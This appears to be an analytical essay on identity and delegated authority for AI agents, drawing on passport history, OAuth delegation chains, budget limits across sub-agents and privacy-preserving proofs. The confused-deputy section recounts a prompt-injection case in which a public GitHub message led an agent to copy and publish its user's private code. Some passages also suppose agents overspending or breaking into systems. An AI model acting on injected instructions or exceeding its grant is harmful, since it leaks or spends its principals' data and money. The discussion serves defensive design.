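On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. It held that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court reasoned that the user accesses the site through the agent. It also said the ban would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon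 asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

When the court ruled against Amazon over Perplexity's AI shopping agent, it was deciding whether to keep a temporary ban, and the lawsuit was still under way. Amazon may yet win at trial, and other courts may reason differently. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

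The reasoning matters for agent credentials because it treats the principal as the visitor and the agent as the principal's tool. A shop that already has the customer's login may find it harder to argue in court that the agent needed separate permission. Shops would have to rely more on technical checks, such as asking for a signature before accepting an order. The ruling on the temporary ban did not settle how far shops may go with such checks.

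### Who gains from checking and who pays

At borders, the burden of a check often falls on people other than those it protects. The European Commission found that passengers bore by far the largest share of the cost of the EU's systematic checks, through longer waits. Its contractor estimated the extra wait at one to 13 minutes and the cost at €0.08 to €0.16 per passenger. If the higher cost corresponds to the longer wait, the estimate values an hour of a passenger's time at about €0.74, which is far too low. Only four states supplied estimates of waiting times, so neither range is reliable.

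The Commission judged the cost proportionate but conceded that nobody can count the attacks the checks prevented. It could point to a rise in matches, which more than doubled in Interpol's database of stolen documents between 2016 and 2018. More searches would produce more matches even if the number of criminals stayed the same, but each match gave police a document or person to investigate.

Governments also pay $18,421.85 for a place in ICAO's directory for 2026, down from $20,795 the year before, according to ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026). This is little for most states, but the reasons non-members gave ICAO for staying out included cost, not knowing about the directory, and not having settled which authority was responsible. When a state searches for stolen passports, the main benefit may go to another country or to the passport's owner, which could help explain why so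 few states searched systematically in 2013.

The glove supplier has a better reason to check, because it loses £8,000 if it ships gloves to a fraudster and nobody pays. If the checks cost £20,000 a year to build and run, they pay for themselves by stopping three such frauds a year. A small supplier that sees one fraud a year would be better off without them, unless a marketplace or card network spread the cost over thousands of sellers.

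The incentive to check disappears if the loss falls on somebody else. If the hospital pays its invoices automatically, a false order charged to its account costs the hospital money, and the supplier may profit from the sale. Card networks dealt with a similar problem when they introduced chip cards in American shops. From October 2015, a shop without a chip reader generally bore the loss from a counterfeit card that a reader would have caught. No such rule applied to CBP, which lost nothing directly when it admitted someone on a forged chip. The hospital's contract with the supplier could copy the card networks' rule by making the supplier pay for any order it accepted without checking the agent's credential.

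## The difference between identity and delegated authority

A supplier can correctly verify the credential of a hospital's purchasing agent and still ship gloves that the hospital never agreed to buy. The check may prove which agent sent the order without showing whose money the agent may spend, or how much. Border officers seldom have this difficulty because most travellers cross on their own behalf. An agent nearly always acts for somebody else, so the supplier may need to check its authority as well as its identity.

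- Who is this? The answer might be a particular purchasing agent, which proves it by signing a challenge with its key.
- Whom does it act for? An agent run by a shared purchasing service might buy for two hospitals, and the supplier needs to know which one will pay.
- What may it do? One hospital might let the agent place orders up to £10,000, while the other lets it only request quotations.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, warns against treating an answer to the first question as an answer to the last.

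### Passports, visas, letters of credence and powers of attorney

Travellers and representatives have long carried different documents to prove identity and delegated authority. A passport identifies its holder. A visa adds a permission, but the destination state issues it, so its nearest counterpart is something the supplier itself would issue, such as a trade account.

An ambassador brings a letter of credence from one head of state to another. In it, the sender names the ambassador and asks the recipient to believe what the ambassador says on the sending country's behalf. The letter does not list what the ambassador may agree to. To sign a treaty, an envoy traditionally carried a separate document called full powers.

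In a power of attorney, a principal authorises someone, the attorney, to do certain things in the principal's name, such as selling a particular house. A bank that receives one will normally ask the attorney for a passport too, because the power of attorney does not prove that the person holding it is the attorney.

| Document | Issuer | Who is this? | Whom does the holder act for? | What may the holder do? |
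|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport | The traveller's state | Name, nationality and photograph | Usually nobody else | Not covered |
| Visa | The destination state | Relies on the passport | Usually nobody else | Travel to the border for a stated purpose |
| Letter of credence | The envoy's head of state | Names the envoy | The envoy's state | Speak for the state in general |
| Power of attorney | The principal | Names the attorney, who proves their identity separately | The principal | The acts it lists |

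A power of attorney is closest to what the purchasing agent needs, because it can set a spending limit and an end date. It can also govern the use of sub-agents, since the person it appoints usually cannot appoint a substitute unless the document allows it. The agent would still need its own key to show that it is the agent the document names.

A letter of credence would be too broad, because it would only ask suppliers to believe the hospital's agent. A supplier could not tell from it that the agent was authorised to order £9,400 of gloves but not £94,000 of office chairs.

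The newsletter article *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent* takes an example from *Hamlet*. Rosencrantz and Guildenstern carry a sealed letter in which the Danish king asks for Hamlet's execution, and Hamlet secretly replaces it with one that orders theirs. The two envoys are who they claim to be and do work for the king, so checking their identity would not have exposed the switch. The seal should have exposed it, but Hamlet had his father's signet ring, the equivalent of a copy of the signing key in a digital system.

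### How one token identifies both the user and the agent

Many companies already use OAuth to let a program act for a person. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes how a program can swap one token for another that shows who is acting for whom. If the hospital's chief buyer wants the agent to order gloves, for example, the new token could show that the agent is acting for the buyer.

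1. The buyer logs in to the hospital's authorisation server, the program that issues its access tokens, and receives a token that identifies the buyer.
2. The agent sends the server this token (the subject token) and another that identifies the agent (the actor token). It also gives the supplier's address and the permission it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this buyer. The buyer's token can itself identify an agent that may do so.
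4. The server issues a new token with the buyer as subject and the agent as actor. The token also states the permission, the supplier for which it is valid and an expiry time, which in one example from Jones and colleagues is a minute away.
5. The agent sends the new token with its order, and the supplier checks it.

Jones and colleagues call this delegation, because the agent keeps its own identity while using some of the buyer's rights. In impersonation, the token identifies only the buyer, so the supplier cannot tell the agent from the buyer. The standard allows both delegation and impersonation. The actor token is optional, and a request without one can only lead to impersonation, so a company can follow the standard and still hide its agents.

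Handing the agent the buyer's own login has the same effect, with fewer limits. Suppose an order for 40,000 gloves arrives at 2 a.m. under that login. The supplier's records attribute it to the buyer, and neither the buyer nor the hospital can prove that the agent placed it. To stop the agent, the hospital has to change the password, which also locks out the buyer. A token that identifies both the buyer and the agent would let the supplier refuse large orders from the agent while still accepting them from the buyer.

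Otsuka and colleagues argue that applying OAuth to agents without changes pushes companies towards this mistake. OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that one program then contacts one service. An agent may act hours later and call several services, so companies let it replay the user's token or give it a broad fixed key.

### Why chains of agents are harder

The purchasing agent might pass the delivery to a freight company's agent, which hires another company's customs agent. Under the token exchange standard, the customs agent's token can contain the whole sequence, with each earlier actor nested inside the next. But the service that receives the token must base its decision on the current actor and the token's main contents, and treat earlier actors as "informational only". A customs office that follows the standard therefore could not use its distrust of the freight company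 as a reason to refuse the request.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, identify three other gaps. The list of actors does not show the limits each actor set for the next. The authorisation server writes the list alone, so the freight agent could later deny having hired the customs agent. The process also cannot be paused to ask the buyer for consent. Liu and colleagues propose adding a signed record of each step, with its limits and, optionally, the delegating agent's own signature. Their draft covers only straight chains and defers the case where two branches lead to the same agent.

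Companies also describe permissions differently. If the hospital grants "buy consumables" and the freight company grants "book shipping", a program at the customs office cannot reliably tell whether the second permission falls within the first. Otsuka and colleagues name two obstacles, this lack of a shared vocabulary and the lack of a widely deployed format for the chain itself. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) adds that limits on later agents often exist only in the token issuer's policy, where outsiders cannot verify them.

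Engineers have made many proposals. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), one participant in a June meeting was tracking more than 70 links on agents and delegation, and complained that it was too much for one person to read. Two months earlier, McGuinness (2026) had written in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications still lacked a consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types.

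An IETF working group has since adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, which began as a private proposal. Adoption only begins the group's work on a standard. The history of Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability* (2026) shows that in July the IETF declined a request for a session on tracing delegation. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that such a session did take place at the later meeting in San Francisco.

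### The narrowing rule

Most proposals for chains share one rule, which is that each grant must be a subset of the one before. If *P* is the set of actions that the purchasing agent may take and *C* is the set it grants to the freight agent, then every action in *C* must also be in *P*, or

*C* ⊆ *P*.

Suppose the hospital lets the purchasing agent order gloves and arrange freight until 30 June, spending up to £10,000. The purchasing agent may let the freight agent arrange freight until 5 June for up to £600. It may not let the freight agent order chairs, spend £12,000 or continue into July.

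Designers enforce the rule in different ways. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), software treats a wider grant as malformed, so it never becomes a valid token. The verifier then checks every step from the last agent back to the first, and does so each time rather than reusing an earlier result. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding infrastructure gives a sub-agent only those of its parent's permissions that suit the sub-agent's role, so an agent that asks for too much receives less than it asked for. In both designs, the decision does not depend on a language model's judgement.

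Ganesan also applies the rule to the assurance levels for keys. If the hospital requires its agent to keep its key in dedicated secure hardware, the agent cannot delegate to another agent that keeps its key in an ordinary file.

### The Agent Passport System

Pidlisnyi's *Agent Passport System (APS)* (2026) is the most detailed of these proposals to use the word "passport". It is an individual submission to the IETF by a single author, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The version of 28 September 2026 is more than 270 pages long and will expire on 1 April 2027 unless Pidlisnyi replaces it.

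In APS, the agent signs its own passport, and Pidlisnyi writes that checking this signature shows only that the agent controlled the key when it signed. The principal signs a separate record naming them as the party the agent acts for. A chain of signed delegations sets out what the agent may do, as a power of attorney would.

Each delegation must cover seven things, and a missing one makes it invalid.

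| Element | What it limits | How a sub-agent's grant must compare |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Permitted actions | All within the parent's |
| Spend | Amount per action and in total | No higher, in the same currency |
| Depth | How many more times agents may delegate | At least one fewer |
| Time | Period of validity | Within the parent's |
| Reputation | The highest reputation score that counts | No higher |
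| Values | Rules the agent has to follow | All the parent's, plus any new ones |
| Reversibility | Whether actions may be impossible to undo | No less reversible |

A sub-agent cannot add two grants together. If it may spend £10,000 for one hospital and £5,000 for another, it cannot place a £12,000 order.

Pidlisnyi acknowledges that recording a required value in a delegation does not show that the agent complies with it, and that the records cover only actions that pass through the system's own checkpoint. If the purchasing agent still had an old API key for the supplier's website, it could place orders that the chain would not record.

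### How two valid limits of £10,000 become £20,000

Suppose the hospital sets a limit of £10,000, and the purchasing agent sends one sub-agent to each of two suppliers, giving each sub-agent a limit of £10,000. No grant exceeds the one before it, and every signature is valid. But when each sub-agent spends its full limit, the hospital has spent £20,000.

Neither supplier did anything wrong, because each saw only one order and a chain of grants that allowed it. If each sub-agent had passed its full limit to two more instead of ordering, the total could have reached £40,000. This is possible because the rule compares each grant only with its parent, so it doesn't limit the total across grants.

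Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, explain that an agent can reuse a permission such as "read this file" but can spend the same money only once. Two sub-agents can hold the same permission to spend, but only one can spend the last pound. They cite a catalogue of 63 budget overruns in working systems. Surapani and colleagues list limits on totals among the main unsolved problems of agent authorisation.

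One remedy is to divide the budget. The purchasing agent could give one sub-agent £6,000 and the other £4,000, leaving nothing for a third. In *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, software sets aside each sub-agent's limit from what the parent has left, so it would reject the second grant of £10,000. But dividing the budget can block an order that the total would cover. If the first sub-agent needs £3,000 and the second needs £5,000, the second cannot place its order, even though the two orders together would cost only £8,000.

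The other remedy is a shared counter. The current version of APS requires one ledger for the whole tree of agents, and the checkpoint must consult it before every order. It allows an order of *q* only if

spent + reserved + *q* ≤ limit

for every agent above the one placing the order. Once the first sub-agent has reserved £6,000, the ledger would refuse the second an order for £5,000 but allow one for £4,000. In March 2026 Pidlisnyi's first version required spending limits to narrow at each step but described no such ledger. None of the software released so far contains one.

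| Method | Most that two sub-agents can spend | If they lose contact with the ledger or each other |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing alone | £20,000 | Both carry on |
| Divided budget | £10,000 | Each can spend its own share |
| Shared counter | £10,000 | Both have to stop |

Zhu and Wang prove that designers cannot avoid this choice. If £4,000 is still unallocated when the sub-agents lose contact, neither can check whether the other has spent it. Both can safely keep spending only if the hospital divided the money beforehand.

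Even a divided budget can be overspent if a message goes missing. Suppose each sub-agent has £5,000 and the second has spent its share. The first sends its order, but the supplier's reply never arrives. The hospital's software assumes that the order failed and transfers the £5,000 to the second sub-agent, which spends it. The first order then goes through, bringing total spending to £15,000. Zhu and Wang's system would keep the first £5,000 reserved until it had proof that the order did not take effect, or write the sum off permanently. It kept to its limits when they simulated crashes and lost messages, but they have not tested it in a working business.

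The supplier cannot solve the problem by checking the signatures more carefully, because they show the spending limits but not what other sub-agents have already spent. The hospital or, for card purchases, the payment network has to keep a running total.

### The confused deputy

An agent can also misuse authority that it holds legitimately. In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a program that he called a confused deputy. It translated users' code and had permission to write to its company's billing file. When a user asked it to save some output and gave the billing file's name as the destination, the program overwrote the company's bills. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the program was, and it had no way to check whose authority it was using.

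Agents are prone to the same confusion because they take in text from many people. Ganesan describes a 2025 case on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker posted a message in a public project, and an agent that read it copied material from its user's private projects and published it. The attacker had no access to those projects, but the agent did because one token covered every project its user could reach.

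The agent was genuine, it worked for that user, and the user had authorised it to read the private projects. The supplier would have received satisfactory answers to all three of its questions.

Narrower authority would have prevented this attack. If the agent's token had covered only the public project, the message could not have caused the agent to retrieve anything private. Similarly, the hospital could use one sub-agent that reads catalogues but cannot place orders, and a second that places orders but does not read catalogues.

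Tool servers often don't separate identity from delegated authority. Otsuka and colleagues note that an agent that logs in to a Model Context Protocol server can usually use every tool on it.

Surapani and colleagues propose that, before each action, a program check what authority the agent holds and where the content that prompted the action came from. The agent could then place an order on an instruction from the hospital's buyer but not on one in a supplier's catalogue. The principle is sensible but may be hard to apply, because the agent also has to take prices and product codes from the catalogue. A language model combines all this text before it acts, so the program cannot always tell which part led to the order.

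Narrowing an agent's authority does not stop misuse within the limits either. A deceptive catalogue might lead the agent to spend £9,400 on overpriced, poor-quality gloves, an order the hospital has authorised it to place.

### Does sound authority make a name unnecessary?

If only the agent's authority matters, the supplier might not need to know who anyone is. Flanagan points out that a service can verify an agent's authority to perform an action without learning who granted it. Shops already accept gift cards on this basis. If the purchasing agent presented a prepaid voucher for £9,400 that the supplier could check with a bank, the supplier could ship the gloves without asking about the hospital.

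The view is right about cases like this one, and it corrects the common mistake of collecting names and treating them as permission. But somebody at the start of the chain still has to be identifiable. The supplier accepts the voucher because it recognises the bank, and it can accept a grant of the hospital's money only if it knows the signing key belongs to somebody entitled to spend it. Pidlisnyi likewise leaves each verifier to decide which starting keys to trust.

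The need for a name is greater when something goes wrong. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. A voucher pays for the gloves, but it does not help the supplier if the agent used its ordering system to copy other customers' records. The supplier could prove that the agent had no authority to do this and still not know whom to sue.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and linking them to an agent or its actions. A court would then have somebody with legal standing to hold responsible. The link could also be evidence that the agent made a contract on a particular principal's behalf. It doesn't necessarily settle who is to blame, because the employee who used the agent, a manager who reviewed its work and their employer might all share responsibility.

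The name does not have to be visible to everyone. Chan and colleagues compare identity binding to a car's number plate, which other drivers can see without learning who owns the car. A trusted intermediary could hold the hospital's name and release it only to those with a legal right to it. The supplier would then have to decide whether the intermediary is likely to keep good records and answer when asked.

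How much the supplier needs to know about the buyer's identity therefore depends on what it could lose after the order. For gloves paid for in advance, a valid voucher may be enough. If the supplier gives thirty days' credit, it needs to identify a hospital it can pursue for the money. If it sells controlled medicines, it may also need to know which person authorised the order, even when the hospital has already paid.

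## Complaints about dehumanisation and the privacy of people behind agents

A supplier that asks for a name protects itself but places some burden on whoever has to give it. Travellers complained about that burden long before anyone designed credentials for software.

### Where the famous phrases come from

In 1835 the Belgian government told Britain that British passports should describe their holders. Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, refused and called such requirements "degrading and offensive", according to the BBC. Lloyd, whom the BBC interviewed, writes on his own blog that Palmerston found the idea of passports "wholly repugnant" to the British. Neither account cites the original letter, so Palmerston's exact words are less certain than the fact that he refused.

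Many of Palmerston's countrymen shared his attitude. A travel handbook of 1852, reprinted in Passport Collector's *How to get a passport in 1850?*, calls submitting to the continental police and their passports "most repugnant to English feelings". It explains that an Englishman thought "five feet nine of respectability" was proof enough of who he was. A passport that Palmerston signed in 1846 describes its bearer only as an English gentleman. Lloyd notes that a French farm worker in 1800, by contrast, could not walk ten kilometres without a passport that recorded the colour of his eyebrows.

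The man with the "intelligent" face was Bassett Digby, an explorer and naturalist. Futility Closet's *Complaint* (2012) dates his letter in The Times to 17 February 1915, about two weeks after Britain introduced its new passport. Digby was obviously joking, but he also had a grievance: "some official utterly unknown to me" had replaced his description of his own face with "oval".

The third phrase, "nasty dehumanisation", is supposedly what British tourists of the 1920s thought of passport photographs and descriptions. The usual citation is to *The Unwanted*, Michael Marrus's 1985 history of European refugees. The phrase circulates without any tourist's name, so it may be a historian's summary. Better evidence that people were annoyed comes from Atlas Obscura's *Passports Were Once Considered Offensive*, which reports that major British and American newspapers ran frequent editorials on what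 people called the "passport nuisance".

### Criminals, features and control

The protesters made at least four different complaints: passports likened them to criminals, reduced them to a few features, took away their control over how they were described, and restricted their movements.

The comparison with criminals had some basis. *Klassen-Grenzen* (Fahrmeir 2008), a study of class and migration control, points out that before 1914 European police tried out fingerprints and body measurements mostly on ex-convicts and pedlars. In *The Passport in America*, Craig Robertson argues that passport photographs brought two traditions into conflict, because most applicants expected a portrait and the State Department wanted something closer to the "scientific" pictures that police took of criminals. A 1930 New York Times editorial described the traveller's "pang of horrid surprise, almost disbelief"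 on seeing the photograph.

Applicants said that their passport photographs did not look like them, while officials treated the photographs as authoritative likenesses. Both could be right, because a portrait photographer tries to capture what a sitter's friends would recognise, while a border officer needs a plain view of the face to compare with a stranger's. In a 1929 letter quoted by the British magazine Prospect, D. H. Lawrence complained that his passport photograph showed "some sweet fellow with a black beard I haven't got". Lawrence's beard was red, and the film had presumably made it look black.

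Travellers also disliked being reduced to a few features. Prospect's *The passport* (2016) gives a typical entry from the early British passport: "Forehead: broad. Nose: large. Eyes: small." The complaint is weak as an objection to the form itself, which only had to help an officer pick out the holder. An officer can see whether a face is oval but not whether it is intelligent. The complaint is stronger when the form replaces other evidence, as it did for a respected doctor who had always relied on reputation but was now judged at the border only by the entries in the booklet.

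Losing control of one's description is more serious, because officials can get it wrong. In an article digitised by Papers Past, an American who registered with the police in Britain in 1919 recalled insisting that his ancestry was American. The policeman thought his name sounded English and replied, "I'll put it down as British, then". In 1923, according to Atlas Obscura, German border guards turned away a Dane who had shaved off the moustache in his passport photograph. He waited nearby until it grew back, then crossed. In 1921, after a missionary cited the biblical ban on graven images, the American State Department ruled that religious beliefs did not excuse anyone from supplying a photograph.

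Some travellers kept more control than others over how their passports presented them. The poet Robert Graves gave his profession as "University Professor" because he expected officials to react with dull respect, whereas "Writer" might have led to questions. In the 1950s and 1960s the socialite Lady Diana Cooper travelled on a passport that showed her dressed as Cleopatra. A border guard would probably not have accepted such a photograph from a migrant labourer.

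### Pass-cards and pass laws

The complaint about restricted movement does not depend on descriptions or photographs, because a government can describe people in detail and still let them travel freely, or record only their names and stop them from travelling.

Prussia, Saxony and Anhalt introduced the German pass-card in 1842 for railway passengers, and a treaty extended it to many more German states in October 1850. Passport Collector's *The German ID-Card* explains that a card cost five silver groschen and lasted a calendar year, and that officials kept the holder's description in a register. Fahrmeir writes that the card let "reliable" frequent travellers move around without applying for each journey.

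The treaty barred travelling journeymen and all jobseekers from getting the cards. Journeymen were craftsmen who had finished their apprenticeships and went from town to town for work, so they had more need to travel than most people. Under the older system that the card supplemented, a traveller normally needed permission for each trip and had to show a passport or a journeyman's book to the police at every longer stop. A merchant with a pass-card and a journeyman without one had both given officials their descriptions, but only the merchant could travel freely for a year.

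Class had a similar effect on the complaints. In *Charge Against Consul*, a 1925 report in Papers Past, an Australian tourist seeking an American visa was amazed when the consulate in Glasgow made him strip for a medical examination in front of Scottish emigrants. The report includes his protest that he was a tourist but does not mention whether any of the emigrants minded.

South Africa's pass laws were far harsher. From the 1950s, black South Africans over 16, first men and later women, had to carry a "reference book" containing a photograph and details of their employment. The 1952 law that created the book had "Abolition of Passes" in its title. Most black South Africans could not stay in a town for more than 72 hours without permission, and police could arrest anyone who failed to produce the book. On 21 March 1960, police in Sharpeville shot and killed 69 people protesting against the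 pass laws. The government repealed the laws in 1986.

A more flattering photograph or a fairer description would not have made any of these people freer, and a more accurate photograph would have made things worse, because it would have been harder to borrow the book of someone with permission to stay. Binding a credential more strongly to its holder makes a checkpoint more effective, whatever the checkpoint is for.

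Issuers can also restrict movement by refusing a passport. The American government denied passports to Mormons in the late 1880s, because it assumed they were going abroad to recruit polygamists, and to suspected communist sympathisers in the 1950s, as Robertson recalls in News@Northeastern's *Tracing the passport's changing role in America* (2010). But free African Americans had sought passports before the Civil War as part of their demand for citizenship, and they saw being refused one as the insult.

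### Does getting used to passports show that the complaints were wrong?

Most people no longer feel insulted when an officer asks for their passport, as protesters did in the 1920s. "We're used to that demand now," Robertson told News@Northeastern. Soomro writes that people generally regard passports and visas as natural, inevitable and fair.

This is partly true of the comparison with criminals. A request for identification implied suspicion when police asked mainly suspects, but it stopped singling people out once officers asked everyone. The travellers of 1920 may have been right about what the request meant at the time, before its meaning changed. When the United States began fingerprinting foreign visitors after the attacks of September 2001, people again objected that they were not criminals, presumably because fingerprinting still suggested an arrest.

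The fact that people got used to passports is poor evidence about whether the other complaints were justified. People stop protesting about things they cannot change, and a traveller who refuses to carry a passport has to stay at home. The Danish traveller would have had the same grievance even if he had been used to such treatment. Black South Africans did not come to accept the pass laws, although some had lived under them all their lives.

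Not everyone got used to identity documents, either. Fahrmeir notes that Britain abolished identity papers for its own citizens after both world wars. In 1954 the novelist Compton Mackenzie was still mocking "unrecognisable" passport photographs. He accepted, though, that the First World War had made some check necessary, partly because junior officers sent home from training were turning up in neutral cities as colonels.

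People who find passports least troublesome also tend to hold the most widely accepted ones. Ye and Zare (2026), in *Tourism mobility (in)justice*, examine how tourists with low-ranking passports deal with extra scrutiny at borders. A British tourist's indifference to passport control is weak evidence that it treats these travellers fairly.

### Which complaints apply to agents

All four complaints assume that there is someone who can be wronged. Whether any AI system can be wronged is unsettled, and nothing suggests that the hospital's purchasing agent minds how its agent card describes it. The people behind agents clearly can be wronged.

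The complaint about being treated like a criminal applies only weakly to the people behind agents. A small trader may resent a supplier that treats every self-hosted agent as a likely fraud, but the trader is not embarrassed at a counter in front of other customers. If every agent had to show a credential, being asked for one would soon carry no more stigma than being asked to log in.

The complaints about reduction and control apply more strongly. A service may judge a person by their agent's record, perhaps a score that combines late payments with mistakes the agent made on its own. The person may never see the record, let alone correct it. Digby, by contrast, could see the word "oval" in his passport and complain to The Times.

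Restricted movement also has a counterpart if people come to need agents for ordinary business. Suppose landlords accept enquiries only from agents with credentials from three large platforms. The platforms' customers would be like the merchants with pass-cards, while someone who has lost their accounts with all three, or cannot afford one, would struggle to find a flat.

### Linking one person's errands

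In December 2026, Flanagan raised a further worry. Websites already track visitors, but an agent's requests can also reveal what its user is trying to achieve and under what constraints. An agent may know that its user has a disability, is looking for a new contract without telling current clients, or is working out whether they can afford to retire. Flanagan contrasts knowing that somebody visited several airline websites with knowing that they asked an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

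No single company needs all of this information, but Flanagan worries that the identifiers companies use to establish trust in an agent could let them combine it.

Suppose a nurse at the hospital has a personal agent that signs every request with the same key. It orders a medicine from a pharmacy, asks a letting agency about flats in one district and applies for a job at another hospital. None of these businesses knows the nurse's name. If they or a data broker compare records, however, the key shows that one person ran all three errands. In a city where a million people use agents, suppose that 1% order that medicine, 2% look for flats in that district and 1% apply for such jobs. If the errands are unrelated, the number of people who match all three is

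1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2.

An agent's linked errands work like a written description with very rare features. As the list of errands grows, it can soon identify the person the agent works for.

A separate key for each service, as Ganesan proposes, removes the easiest way to link the errands. Separate keys do not help if the agent gives all three businesses the same email address or describes the nurse's situation in more detail than they need, so the agent also has to send each business only what its errand requires.

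### The surveillance objection

A broader objection is that agent IDs could become an instrument of mass surveillance. An issuer that checks an agent's safety before certifying it may need to examine the agent's instructions and stored knowledge as well as its model. For a personal agent, these could include the user's illnesses, travel plans and love affairs. Governments would want to control such an issuer, and most people do not live in liberal democracies, where courts and journalists might restrain it. One suggested remedy is to require full IDs only from business and government agents. A personal agent would carry just a user ID and perhaps the model version, and its operator would disclose personal data only under a court order.

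The objection is strongest against schemes that inspect every agent. The basic ID that Chan and colleagues propose does not require inspection, because an issuer can assign an identifier without reading anybody's instructions. But the issuer can still learn a lot from checks on the credential. If every business asks it whether the nurse's credential is still valid, it sees a pharmacy, a letting agency and a rival hospital asking about the same person within a week. Short-lived credentials avoid these queries, as do cancellation lists that businesses download in full.

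The case for tracing agents is just as serious. Suppose an agent breaks into the pharmacy's system and copies the nurse's prescriptions. The nurse's privacy now depends on somebody finding out who ran the agent. Anonymity would protect the thief rather than the people whose records the agent copied. Tracing also matters in everyday disputes. Flanagan asks who should pay if an agent exceeds its user's budget, buys something the user has forbidden or discloses confidential information by mistake.

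Exempting personal agents would also give dishonest businesses a reason to pose as private individuals. The wholesaler with 200 agents could register them all as personal and keep rating itself. A court can order a company to disclose a user's identity only if the company has recorded it. The suggested remedy therefore requires that somebody be able to trace a personal agent. The remaining disagreement is about who keeps the record and when they may open it.

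### Proving a mandate without naming the hospital

Cryptography can narrow this disagreement by letting an agent prove what a supplier needs to know and little else. Suppose the hospital is short of gloves and wants to hide this from suppliers, who might raise their prices. Its purchasing agent needs to prove that it is authorised to spend £9,400 on gloves without revealing whose agent it is.

The hospital cannot sign this mandate itself, because the supplier would need the hospital's public key to check the signature, and that key would identify the hospital. A delivery to the hospital's address would also identify it. A consortium of 200 hospitals could instead sign mandates for its members, pay for their orders and receive the goods at its own warehouse.

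In selective disclosure, the holder of a signed credential reveals some of its entries and hides the rest. A common method uses hashes.

1. The consortium writes a mandate with four entries: the hospital's name, the permitted goods, the £10,000 limit and the expiry date.
2. It adds a different long random number to each entry, hashes each result and signs the list of four hashes.
3. The agent sends the supplier the signed list, together with the goods, limit and expiry date and their random numbers. It keeps back the name and its random number.
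4. The supplier hashes the three entries it has received and checks that the results are on the signed list.

The random numbers stop the supplier from hashing the names of all 200 hospitals and looking for a match. But the agent shows the same signed list each time, so two suppliers that compare records can tell they have dealt with the same buyer. The consortium could avoid this by issuing the agent a batch of single-use mandates, each with its own random numbers and key.

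A zero-knowledge proof goes further by convincing a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. One of the simplest shows that the agent knows a secret number, here 7. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so the agent's public number is 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128.

1. The agent picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The supplier sends back a random challenge from 0 to 10, say 3.
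3. The agent calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so it subtracts 22 and sends 3.
4. The supplier checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³. Both leave 8.

The supplier cannot work out the 7 from this answer, because it does not know the random 4 that the agent added. An agent that did not know the secret could prepare a correct answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges. Real systems use enormous numbers, so that nobody can work out the secret from the public number or pass by luck.

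This small proof still uses a public number that could identify the agent. More elaborate proofs hide that number too. The purchasing agent could prove that it holds a mandate signed by the consortium, that the mandate covers gloves and has not expired, and that its limit is at least £9,400. The supplier would see neither the signature nor the exact limit, and each proof would look different.

| What the supplier learns | Whole mandate | Selective disclosure | Zero-knowledge proof |
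|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's name | Yes | No | No |
| The exact spending limit | Yes | Yes, if the supplier needs to check it | No, only that it covers the order |
| Whether two orders used the same mandate | Yes | Yes, unless the agent uses a new one each time | No |

Neither method hides the order itself. If only one hospital in the consortium uses a particular size of surgical glove, the supplier can guess who is buying.

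Hiding the buyer also stops suppliers from noticing that two orders draw on the same £10,000 mandate, so the consortium would have to keep the running total when it pays.

### What this costs investigators

Suppose whoever placed an order also used the supplier's ordering system to copy other customers' records. The supplier has a valid proof that the agent held a mandate, but the proof could have come from any of the 200 hospitals. The consortium knows which hospitals received mandates but may not be able to tell which mandate produced the proof. An investigator would have to question all 200 and hope that their records were complete and had not been falsified.

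Investigators also lose the ability to spot patterns. They often find fraud by noticing the same account in many small, suspicious transactions, none of which would justify a court order by itself. If every proof looks different, those transactions appear to come from unrelated buyers.

A pseudonym that stays the same at one supplier but differs between suppliers can restore part of this ability. The glove supplier could then ban an agent that had cheated it. A rating site could also count the wholesaler's agents as one reviewer, if the issuer allowed each principal only one pseudonym per site. An investigator still could not follow the agent from one supplier to the next.

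To make the hospital's name recoverable, the agent could attach it in encrypted form and prove that it had encrypted the right name. A separate body would hold the key and decrypt the name only under a court order. But a foreign court order might take months, and a key holder that had closed or lost its key could not decrypt the name.

Whoever holds that key could also decrypt every other buyer's name, so the surveillance objection returns. Designers can divide the key among three bodies so that using it requires two of them. This protects buyers from one dishonest official or one stolen share, but not from a government that can give orders to two of the bodies, so the three would need to be in different countries. Each request would then take longer, and an investigator might need approval from two foreign courts to identify the buyer of some gloves.
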